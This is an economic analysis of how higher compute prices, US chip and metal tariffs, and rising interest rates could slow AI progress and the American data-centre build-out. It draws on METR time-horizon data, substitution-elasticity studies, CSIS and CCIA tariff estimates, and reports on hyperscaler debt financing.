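A worked example, not a published forecast, roughly illustrates the size of that extra effect. Suppose a lab's compute would triple each year, the rate in Dwarkesh Patel's scarcity argument, and time horizons would double every four months. Suppose also that the price elasticity is 1, so the lab keeps to its planned budget. Under the proportional rule, its time horizon falls behind by as many months as its compute does.

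| Price of compute, compared with the original plan | Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time of time horizon | Delay after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 3-fold | 4 months | none |
| 20 per cent higher, once | 3-fold after the rise | 4 months | 2 months |
| Twice as high, once | 3-fold after the rise | 4 months | 7.5 months |
| A further 20 per cent higher every year | 2.5-fold | 4.8 months | 10 months |
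| No more yearly improvement in hardware | 2.1-fold | 5.9 months | 19 months |

The last row assumes that the price of hardware with a given performance would otherwise have fallen by 30 per cent a year, the rate that *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) uses.

After a single 20 per cent price rise, the time horizon of the lab's models (the length of tasks they can handle) is about 29 per cent shorter at any given date than it would otherwise have been. If the price rises by a further 20 per cent every year, the gap keeps widening, and over three years the time horizon grows about 180-fold instead of 512-fold.

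The delay is proportional to the elasticity. A one-off price rise of 20 per cent delays progress by one month if the elasticity is 0.5, and by four months if it is 2. The example also assumes that the lab immediately pays the new price for all of its compute, with no long contracts or chips it already owns.

By this estimate, a tariff that raises prices once matters much less than chips and memory improving more slowly for good. Even if hardware stopped improving, time horizons would still double about twice a year.

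### Measured progress since the forecast

Time horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month doubling in the forecast. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, using a revised set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. Part of the difference comes from the revised tasks, because METR's older tasks gave 165 days for the same period.

The online post *METR Time Horizons* interprets the new data as growth of about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It expects growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Labs could expand it much faster than their total compute while it used only a small share of that compute, but this source of growth runs out as the share gets larger.

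Anthropic showed no sign of such a slowdown by October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considered that share very uncertain.

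The proportional rule can't explain this. If progress became twice as fast without faster compute growth, either the multiplier doubled or something other than compute now drives much of the progress. In the worked example, a one-off price rise of 20 per cent still delays progress by about two months if the multiplier doubled, but by only about one month if half of the progress no longer depends on compute. But AI research assistants themselves run on accelerators, so progress that relies on them still incurs compute costs.

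Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Infobae also reports METR's warnings that the index of progress covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no evidence that a lack of compute, data or new algorithms would hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding.

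Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such measures greatly overstate how much useful work AI can do. He points to data from inside OpenAI, where the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. If he is right, the doubling times in the worked example are too short for real work, whatever happens to the price of compute.

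Even on METR's own tasks, some tenfold increases in time horizon are easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A constant γ treats the two increases as equal, so growth measured in the easier range is a poor guide to how much compute longer tasks will need. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

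The forecast for the slower period hasn't been tested yet, because OpenAI's projected slowdown begins only around 2028. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025, which doesn't suggest an earlier slowdown.

Forecasts that cost would limit AI are older than this model. In *AI and Compute* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties would slow the growth of compute in the largest training runs. That compute had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grown more than elevenfold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the long-run rate since 2010 is only four- to fivefold a year. Lohn and Musser were therefore right that the old pace was unsustainable,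 but slower growth was still enough to produce GPT-4 in 2023.

### Whether researchers' work can replace compute

A lab that can't afford as many experiments might hire more researchers to choose and design them better. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how well this works by estimating the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. This elasticity is above 1 if the two are substitutes and 0 if more researchers achieve nothing without more compute.

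Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. If labs use much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, compute and employees are good substitutes.

When they measured compute in the ordinary way, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58. They then measured it by the number of experiments near the size of the largest models that a lab could run, reasoning that researchers need bigger experiments as models grow. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0. The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment at the scale of the largest models became more expensive.

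The higher estimate doesn't account for better algorithms, which let researchers learn more from the same amount of compute, so the effective price of research compute had fallen further than rental prices suggested. When Whitfill and Wu corrected for this, assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. The near-zero estimate barely changed. Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 2.58 makes researchers and compute substitutes, while one of 0.89 makes them complements. The corrected estimate is too imprecise to rule out an elasticity of 1, so it doesn't settle which they are either.

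If the price of compute rises by 20 per cent and wages stay the same, a lab that minimises its costs cuts compute per researcher by about 38 per cent with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, by 15 per cent with 0.89, and not at all with 0. A larger cut suggests that progress would slow less, because it means researchers can do more of the work that compute was doing.

The data for such a calculation are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimates for the same year suggest that research compute was the larger of the two, since final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute. A different constant ratio would not change the results, but Whitfill and Wu say that a ratio that shifted over time could make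 the near-zero estimate badly wrong. Their staff figures also include people who don't do research. And since compute became much cheaper over the period, the data contain little evidence of how labs react when it becomes more expensive.

### Compute bottlenecks when AI does the research

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and eight colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings inconclusive. They ask when AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. If that happened, expensive hardware would matter much less.

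Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Under their assumptions, progress accelerates by itself if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity after the company's models improved by 16 points, which is about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI probably hasn't reached the threshold, but that the gain per point has been rising and could cross it soon.

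A shortage of compute could slow the loop because automated researchers need inference compute to work and may produce ideas faster than a lab can test them. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work kept producing improvements for longer.

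Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be of use. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found algorithms improving about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. To show where this could lead, they give an extreme example:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute and A is the quality of algorithms. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, from 10 to 100, adds nothing until the lab gets more compute. If AI progress worked this way, expensive hardware would keep many of researchers' discoveries from improving capability.

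However, labs may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stayed scarce, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs, as academic researchers already do. An expected and lasting price rise might then slow progress less than past data suggest, because labs would have time to change what they work on. Cunningham and colleagues propose that labs randomly give teams different amounts of staff and experimental compute, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the compute.

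The paper also describes a financial loop in which better models earn more revenue, which pays for more compute. Higher hardware prices weaken this loop because each dollar of revenue buys less compute. This effect is slow because labs still pay for much of their growth with investors' money.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds a self-sustaining software loop in 49 per cent of his simulations, which draw uncertain inputs from ranges in the published evidence. He warns that this is not the probability of such a loop. His model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. The 49 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the loop would withstand more expensive chips.

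### Progress at a fixed inference budget

Newer models often need much more inference compute per answer because they are larger or generate long chains of reasoning first. Gundlach and colleagues asked how fast benchmark scores would have risen without the extra spending. They used test results and token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate what each model cost to run on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), mock problems for the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering tasks).

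Gundlach and colleagues first estimated how quickly scores improved over time, then repeated the calculation with cost held fixed. Their main sample was models that offered the best score for their price when they appeared. At a fixed cost, progress was about half as fast on GPQA-Diamond, about 19 per cent slower on SWE-bench Verified, and about 15 per cent slower on AIME. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have improved programming and mathematics without directly raising the cost of running a model.

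Their estimates also imply that if running a model became 20 per cent more expensive, a user with a fixed budget would lose the equivalent of about 1.8 months of progress on GPQA-Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, and 1.5 months on AIME. These losses are close to the two months in the worked example, although that example concerned the compute used to develop new models.

The agreement may be partly luck. On AIME, models that cost 10 cents to run matched the scores of $1 models from only about three months earlier. If a tenfold difference in cost corresponds to three months, a 20 per cent difference corresponds to about a week. The samples are also small. The SWE-bench Verified result is based on 13 observations, and among the seven models that set new records on GPQA-Diamond, holding cost fixed made no difference. More expensive models also differ from cheaper ones in other ways, so the numbers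 don't show what would happen if the same model became more expensive to run.

Hardware prices matter less to people who are content with a given level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME. Without hardware improvements, these costs would still have fallen 3.7-fold and 8.2-fold a year, because algorithms improved and competition between providers cut prices.

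Over the same period, the cost of running the best-performing model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues expect this to slow the development of new models as well, because reinforcement learning requires a model to make many attempts at difficult tasks, and each attempt uses inference compute. Higher hardware prices would therefore affect a lab developing a new model more than a customer for whom last year's model is good enough.

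## Tariff studies of the American data-centre build

A tariff raises prices from the supply side, so it should show the effect of higher prices on building more clearly than rising rents can. The American government announced a series of tariffs from early 2025, and several organisations calculated how much these would cost data-centre builders. CSIS published the most complete accounting, in a short commentary in 2025 and a longer brief in 2026.

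### The two CSIS estimates

CSIS estimated in *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout* that tariffs already in force or proposed would add $75–100 billion to the cost of American AI infrastructure over five years, which it equated with 15–20 fewer hyperscale facilities. Both ends of the range imply $5 billion per facility, so the facility count is just the added cost divided by the price of one site. Spread evenly, the added cost would be $15–20 billion a year, or 4–6 per cent of the $350 billion that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend on AI data centres in 2025.

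CSIS did not show how it calculated the $75–100 billion range. The range can't include the 100 per cent chip tariff that President Trump had just proposed. CSIS expected that tariff to raise the cost of AI servers by up to 75 per cent. If servers take up about half of those four companies' budget, even a 50 per cent rise would have cost them around $90 billion in a single year.

The commentary also predicted that the largest companies would absorb higher costs for a while, and that labs and startups with budgets under $10 million a year would lose access to frontier compute. Those labs and startups could not have trained a frontier model anyway, since GPT-4's training run alone cost about $40 million.

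In the 2026 brief, CSIS starts from the $2.7 trillion that it expects American data centres to cost by 2030. It then adds tariffs of 25, 50 and 100 per cent under four sets of exemptions. The calculation for the case where Taiwan is exempt runs as follows:

1. The United States imports about 60 per cent of the chips it uses. About 44.2 per cent of its logic chips, the kind that perform calculations, come from Taiwan.
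2. If Taiwan is exempt, the tariff applies to the remaining 15.8 per cent.
3. The chips in the planned data centres cost $1.2 trillion, and a 100 per cent tariff raises this by 31.6 per cent, or $379 billion.

The last step looks wrong. A 100 per cent tariff on 15.8 per cent of the chips should raise the chip bill by 15.8 per cent, or $190 billion. CSIS's figure for a tariff without exemptions, $1.44 trillion, is also double the $720 billion (60 per cent of $1.2 trillion) that its inputs imply. CSIS may have counted the whole new price of each taxed chip, which is twice the old price, instead of only the increase.

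| Imports that pay the tariff | CSIS's figure at 100 per cent | Recalculated at 100 per cent | Recalculated at 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips and all products that contain them | $1.44 trillion | $720 billion | $180 billion |
| Products that contain chips, but not loose chips | about a fifth less | $580 billion | $140 billion |
| All chips and products, except Taiwan's | $379 billion | $190 billion | $47 billion |
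| Only those of firms without American manufacturing plans | very little | very little | very little |

Exempting chips imported on their own saves data-centre builders only about a fifth of the tariff cost, because roughly 80 per cent of the chips that the United States imports arrive inside other goods, such as servers. Builders avoid nearly all of the cost if the exemption covers companies that invest in American manufacturing, since Nvidia, its manufacturer TSMC, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all promised such investment.

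The recalculated figures may be too low because they use a 60 per cent import share, which is an average for all chips. CSIS noted that the United States did not then produce the GPUs that AI needs. The country fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of the chips it requires, according to the presidential proclamation that set the current chip tariff, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). If data-centre builders import 90 per cent of their chips, a 100 per cent tariff without exemptions would cost them about $1.1 trillion. CSIS's total may therefore be more accurate than its arithmetic suggests. CSIS doesn't expect the government to impose such a broad tariff.

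### Responses that a fixed building plan leaves out

CSIS adds a tax to a list of planned purchases and assumes that companies still buy everything on the list. This is a reasonable way to compare tariffs, but it can't show how much a tariff would reduce the compute companies end up with. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, wrote in June 2026 that a broad chip tariff would either curtail data-centre construction or drastically raise its cost. Curtailing construction could slow AI progress, whereas the companies' shareholders would mostly bear the higher cost.

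On the recalculated figures, a 100 per cent tariff without exemptions raises the cost of the whole building plan by 27 per cent. With a price elasticity of 1, builders buy 21 per cent less. If compute would otherwise triple each year, this puts them about two and a half months behind schedule. CSIS's own figure, a 53 per cent increase, would mean a delay of nearly five months. A 25 per cent tariff would delay them by about three weeks.

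Even those delays apply only to American sites. A company can put its servers in another country and have its American staff use them over the internet, in which case the tariff moves compute abroad without eliminating it. If chip factories are already running at full capacity, a tariff in one country doesn't reduce the number of chips they make. Sellers may either lower their pre-duty prices to keep American customers or sell more to buyers elsewhere. American chipmakers could not quickly replace lost imports, because a new factory takes over three years to go from permit to first production.

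Studies that leave out responses to tariffs can also underestimate the harm. A company that doesn't know whether next year's servers will be subject to a 25 per cent tariff may hold off building a site that would have been profitable with or without it.

*Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimates how builders would respond to a chip tariff. CCIA treats a 25 per cent tariff as a 15.6 per cent tax on construction, and so expects companies to move, cancel or delay about 20 per cent of the data centres planned for 2026–2030, worth $450 billion. If all of this were lost compute, the implied price elasticity would be about 1.5, well above the 0.2 to 0.7 that energy modellers assume. But CCIA doesn't separate a site that moves to Canada from one that is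 never built.

The 15.6 per cent figure is high. It implies that the tariff would apply to about 62 per cent of a data centre's cost, compared with 27 per cent using CSIS's inputs. For that to be true, nearly all of the computing equipment would have to be imported and taxed at its full value. CCIA also counts the $450 billion as lost GDP, but much of that money would have been spent on imported hardware, which adds nothing to American GDP.

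CCIA also financially supported CSIS's 2026 brief, whose main recommendation is a five-year exemption for data-centre chips. CSIS publishes enough of its inputs for readers to check the result, which matters more than who paid, but the two estimates are not independent.

### The predictions of 2025 and the duties companies paid

When Trump announced tariffs on most of the world in April 2025, he exempted chips. Goldman (2025) argued in *Here's why tariff shock could hit AI's data center boom* that data centres still had plenty of exposure through the other goods they contain. A month later, ITIF estimated in *Short-Circuited* (2025) that a blanket 25 per cent tariff on chips would cost the American economy a cumulative $1.4 trillion over ten years and make its industries less competitive while China was subsidising its own. The $1.4 trillion is lost output across the whole economy, so its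 similarity to CSIS's $1.44 trillion is a coincidence.

ITIF expected the government to collect only $21 billion from that tariff over ten years. At a rate of 25 per cent, this implies about $84 billion of taxed imports, far less than the United States imports in AI hardware in a single year, so ITIF can't have assumed that the tariff would apply to most servers. The predicted loss is 67 times the revenue because ITIF expects businesses to buy less information technology and become less productive. The prediction has not been tested, because the government had not imposed a blanket chip tariff by late November 2026.

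The exemptions grew to cover most of what a data centre contains. *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom* reports that the largest, for computers and their parts, covered $34 billion of imports a month. Waugh found that about 69 per cent of AI-related imports were on at least one exemption list (reported in Fortune, 2026). At the end of 2025 these imports paid an average tariff of 4.5 per cent, compared with 12.1 per cent for other goods.

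Fortune reported that Waugh counted $265 billion of AI-related imports in 2025. A 4.5 per cent tariff on those imports comes to about $12 billion a year, not far below CSIS's forecast of $15–20 billion, which also included tariffs that had only been proposed. CSIS's cost forecast may therefore have been about right, but that doesn't establish that its comparison of the cost with lost facilities was.

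Builders did pay for the metal tariffs. During 2025 the administration raised its duties on steel and aluminium to 25 and then 50 per cent, and from August it charged 50 per cent on copper products other than refined copper. Steel and aluminium go into the building, the racks and the cooling equipment, and copper into the cables and electrical gear. In April 2026 the administration excluded GPU boards, accelerator cards and server racks from the metal tariffs. Backup generators, switchgear and power distribution units aren't on the list of taxed products either. CSIS estimates that items making up about 64 per cent of a facility's cost aren't subject to the metal duties. The items still taxed are mostly structural steel and some cooling equipment, and even American-made cooling systems contain 30 to 60 per cent imported parts. CSIS considers the cost of the metal tariffs small compared with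 that of a broad chip tariff.

Investment grew quickly, and the tariffs did not visibly slow the American build. Capital Economics, a research firm, expected hyperscalers' spending to double to about $800 billion in 2026 and reach $1 trillion in 2027, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. The expected increase in 2026 alone was about $400 billion, more than thirty times the $12 billion in duties.

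This is nevertheless a weak test of whether tariffs slow AI, because importers didn't pay them on most AI hardware. With an elasticity of 1, a 4.5 per cent rise in the price of compute would delay a company by about two weeks, which nobody could detect when spending doubled within a year. If importers had paid the same 12.1 per cent on AI hardware as on other goods, the delay would have been five to six weeks, which would also have been hard to detect.

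Officials also chose the exemptions to protect the build. The proclamation's stated aims include using imported chips to "accelerate AI innovation in the United States". The tariff on AI hardware was low because the government considered AI important, so 2025 was not a natural experiment. The metal tariffs don't solve this problem. A company that wants more servers needs more buildings for them, so its steel purchases can rise with the demand for AI even when steel costs more.

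Tariffs that never took effect may still have led companies to order servers sooner. How much of the 2026 boom came from this early buying is unknown. People in Taiwan's chip industry told UDN (*半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*) that the previous year's tariffs had had little real effect on their business.

### The law in November 2026

The proclamation imposing the chip tariff is dated 14 January 2026 in the Federal Register, and the tariff took effect the next day. All of the AI hardware imported in 2025 therefore arrived before this tariff existed. CSIS's brief dates the proclamation to January 2025, but this must be a mistake, since CSIS also reports that the investigation behind the tariff began in April 2025.

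Trump imposed the chip tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. The rate is 25 per cent, and it applies to a narrow class of advanced chips and some products that contain them. The chips include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act*. Chips for use in American data centres are exempt, as are chips for several other uses, including research, repairs, startups and the public sector. Importers pay the tariff on chips they bring in only to re-export, because the proclamation allows no refund.

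Because of the exemption, importers paid almost no duty on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the United States in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*. A 25 per cent duty on all of them would have come to about $36 billion.

Trump can end the exemption. The proclamation describes a second phase, after trade negotiations, with broader tariffs at a "significant" rate and relief for companies that invest in American chipmaking. It also required the Commerce Secretary to update Trump by 1 July 2026 on the market for data-centre chips, so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. Stan (2026) noted in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that no update had appeared by late August and that operators were planning new sites without knowing whether the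 tariff would change. The proclamation doesn't require the Secretary to publish the update, so he may have delivered it privately.

That month Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* relayed a report that the government might scrap the exemption. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that on 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a "targeted" policy under which companies that produce in the United States would not pay tariffs. This policy resembles the CSIS scenario in which tariffs add very little to the cost of the build.

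Other tariffs rest on different laws. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the broad tariffs that Trump had imposed in 2025 under emergency powers. In July the US Trade Representative (USTR) imposed duties of 10 or 12.5 per cent on goods from 60 economies over forced labour, according to Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026). Importers are challenging those duties at the Court of International Trade, which had not ruled by 26 November. The law firm doesn't say whether the duties apply to servers.

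On 25 November USTR (2026) ruled that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies burdens American commerce, and proposed tariffs of 15 to 35 per cent. Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* explains that these would restore much of the tariff regime the Supreme Court had struck down. Servers, storage, chips and most chipmaking equipment would again be exempt, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*, although tariffs on technology from China would rise by up to 10 per cent. The proposal is not in force. USTR will hold a hearing on 25 January 2027 and must announce its final decision by 11 March. It made no ruling on Mexico, which sold the United States $80 billion of servers in 2025, nearly as much as Taiwan.

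In late November, the US government had still not announced a rate for the broader chip tariff. According to UDN, Taiwan's government says it has secured a tariff exemption for its chips within a quota and a maximum rate of 15 per cent beyond it. A 15 per cent tariff on every Taiwanese chip in CSIS's plan would cost about $80 billion by 2030, or 3 per cent of the planned spending.

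## Borrowing costs and data-centre investment from 2022 to 2026

A rise in interest rates looks like a better natural experiment than the tariffs, because central banks usually raise rates to curb inflation, not in response to AI, and the American government exempted most AI hardware from the tariffs. America's Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5 per cent by mid-2023. Long-term rates jumped again in 2026. The yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds, which influences most long-term borrowing costs, had its sharpest quarterly rise this century in the three months to September, according to The Business Times' *Market sell-off, rising rates test AI data centre deal boom* (2026).

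### Offices and data centres after 2022

American office construction fell soon after the Fed began raising rates in 2022, but data-centre construction kept growing (Slok, *Why Higher Rates Are Slowing the Economy Less Than in Past Cycles*, 2026). Spending on data-centre buildings rose from about $10 billion in 2021 to an annual rate of about $40 billion in the first half of 2025, according to *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (2025), by Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board.

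Torsten Slok concludes that high expected returns have made AI spending "largely indifferent" to interest rates. In May, he had made a stronger claim in *Fed Fighting FOMO* (Slok, 2026), writing that the Fed's decisions didn't matter to the data-centre build-out because hyperscalers were afraid of missing out. Rates had been rising for some months by then, and analysts were still raising their forecasts of capital spending for 2027.

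Slok is chief economist of Apollo, an asset manager that finances data centres and so benefits when investors expect construction to continue. This interest is a reason to check his interpretation of the construction figures, but the figures themselves come from the US Census Bureau.

One of Slok's explanations undercuts the claim that AI spending is insensitive to borrowing costs. Another of his posts for Apollo, *AI Boom*, argues that the rising share prices of seven large technology companies ultimately paid for the data centres, and that overall financial conditions matter more than the Fed's policy rate. If so, capital may not have become more expensive for these companies, in which case the episode can't show how they behave when it does.

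Even if the companies' cost of capital did rise, the effect would have been hard to see. Ten-year Treasury yields rose by about three percentage points between the start of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. If the cost of capital rose by the same amount, the yearly cost of Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site would increase by about 13 per cent, and with a price elasticity of 1, companies would build about 11 per cent less. Spending on data-centre buildings roughly quadrupled between 2021 and 2025. If that growth already reflects an 11 per cent cut, spending would otherwise have grown about four-and-a-half-fold, but we can't tell from actual spending alone whether the cut happened.

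Higher interest rates should reduce investment in offices more than in data centres, even if developers of both respond to costs in the same way, because the cost of buildings is more sensitive to interest rates than the cost of servers. A rise of three percentage points would increase an office's yearly cost by about 23 per cent. Offices also lost tenants to remote working during the same years, which would have reduced construction at any interest rate.

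Data centres may have contributed to the fall in other construction. Horwich (2026) explains in a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article, *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, that they raise the cost of building materials and could draw money away from housing. Private investment as a share of American GDP has stayed roughly flat since 2018 despite the AI boom, because housing's share has fallen. If the same pressures affected offices, AI demand would have caused part of the gap between office and data-centre construction.

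The timing also makes it hard to isolate the effect of interest rates. Brandsaas and colleagues found that developers' new plans for data centres were worth only about $7 billion a year from 2019 to 2022. The total rose sharply in late 2023, reached almost $300 billion in 2024 and passed $900 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The Fed made its last increase in July 2023 and began cutting in September 2024, so developers announced most of this planned investment after rates had started to fall. Rates were still far higher than in 2021, so they didn't prevent the boom. It is unknown how much larger the boom would have been at 2021's rates.

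Until late 2025, the largest buyers also paid for their investment almost entirely from retained earnings, which insulated the data-centre build-out from credit markets, according to *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a Liberty Street Economics post by Simone Lenzu, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. A company that spends its own cash gives up the interest it could have earned, but it doesn't need a lender who could refuse to lend or demand a higher rate after a bad quarter.

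### The shift from cash to debt

Lenzu reports that in the third quarter of 2025, the largest American technology companies for the first time spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations. They raised over $100 billion of new debt. Hyperscalers issued more than $100 billion in bonds alone that year, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). By early December 2026 they had issued another $279 billion, according to a Reuters figure cited in *CoreWeave Anleihen* (2026), a German market report.

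Bond issues understate the borrowing, because hyperscalers also use arrangements that the BIS calls shadow borrowing. A typical one works as follows:

1. Investors set up a separate company to build or buy a data centre. The hyperscaler usually takes a minority stake.
2. The company borrows most of the money from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, and from other large investors.
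3. The hyperscaler signs a long lease or promises to buy the site's capacity, and may guarantee part of the debt.
4. The company uses the lease payments to repay its lenders.

The hyperscaler gets its data centre without paying for construction upfront, and most of the debt stays off its balance sheet. Its reported capex and debt therefore understate what it has committed to.

By the start of 2026, private credit funds had more than $200 billion of loans outstanding to AI-related companies, a broad category that includes cloud and data companies, according to *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026). These loans made up almost 8 per cent of all private credit, up from less than 1 per cent. The companies paid 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark rate, compared with 6.1 for borrowers in other sectors. Aldasoro and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with AI companies'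 share prices. Shareholders were paying for exceptional profits while lenders treated the same companies as average risks, so one group was probably wrong.

Borrowing should make investment more sensitive to interest rates. Economists describe a pecking order in which companies spend their own cash first because it is cheaper than outside finance and depends less on market rates. A company that has used up its cash must borrow at the market rate plus a premium for its own risk. In *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* (Econbrowser, July 2026), the economist Menzie Chinn applied this reasoning to hyperscalers and warned that their capital spending might be more sensitive to interest rates than before. He added that falling technology share prices would also raise their cost of capital.

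Higher interest rates take time to have an effect, because borrowers prefer to fix their rates for years. Most of the hyperscalers' 2025 bonds have maturities of more than five years. Private loans usually carry a floating rate, but a borrower can agree a swap with a bank, paying a fixed rate and receiving the floating one. A rise in rates then makes new data centres more expensive without changing the costs of those already financed at fixed rates.

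These financing habits also affect interest rates. In *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls calculate that $300 billion of highly rated AI bonds in 2026 would expose investors to about an eighth as much long-term interest-rate risk as the US Treasury's borrowing. Investors want higher yields for taking on that risk. AI demand has also raised the prices of memory and electrical equipment, which adds to the inflation that the Fed is trying to curb. The AI boom therefore helped cause the 2026 rate rise, which makes that rise less independent of AI investment than the one in 2022.

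### The credit squeeze of autumn 2026

The cost of borrowing for sites used by CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, fell quickly between November 2025 and June 2026. In June Applied Digital, which builds data centres, raised $1.59 billion at 7 per cent for a site that CoreWeave would use, compared with 10 per cent in November, as Stan reported in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (2026). CoreWeave itself sold unsecured bonds in June at a yield of about 9.7 per cent. Holders of these bonds have no claim on particular chips or contracts if the company fails.

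The yield on those bonds reached 15 per cent in the week of 12 October, according to CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout*. A bond's yield rises when its price falls, so investors who bought in June had lost about a quarter of their money on paper. CoreWeave's shares fell 15 per cent in four days. Mint's *The riskiest corner of the AI trade is crashing into higher rates* reports that shares in two other neoclouds, Nebius and IREN, fell by 15 and 14 per cent that week.

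The annual cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default for five years rose to between 10 and 12 per cent of the insured amount. One data provider used this price to calculate a default probability above 60 per cent, which overstates what traders expect because the price also includes a reward for taking the risk. In late November, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of a CoreWeave bankruptcy by 2029 at 28 per cent, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026).

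In the week of the October fall, investors demanded a higher extra yield for the risk that CoreWeave would fail. Higher interest rates were not the immediate cause of the fall, as the ten-year Treasury yield was 5.19 per cent on 14 October, almost unchanged from the previous reading of 5.21 per cent, according to ABC Money's *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Hit Record 1,038bp* (2026). But CoreWeave needs to keep borrowing, so the rise in Treasury yields over the summer made its future loans more expensive and the company a greater risk.

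Three planned stock-market listings were also pulled or paused within about a week: Firmus, a data-centre company backed by Nvidia; SB Energy, backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank; and a property trust for AirTrunk, which is owned by the investment firm Blackstone. Firmus had hoped to raise $5 billion. It struggled to persuade investors that it could meet its revenue projections while carrying about $30 billion of debt, The Business Times reports.

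Other sources of money remained available. Buyers had agreed $21.3 billion of deals for Asian data centres by 13 October, more than double the total for 2025. The sector had also borrowed $22.3 billion and raised $5.4 billion by selling shares, only 4.6 per cent less than it had raised from shares a year earlier. Private lending fell 28 per cent year on year in the third quarter, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*, but that figure covers every industry, and private lenders were losing business to cheaper loans that banks arrange and sell on to investors.

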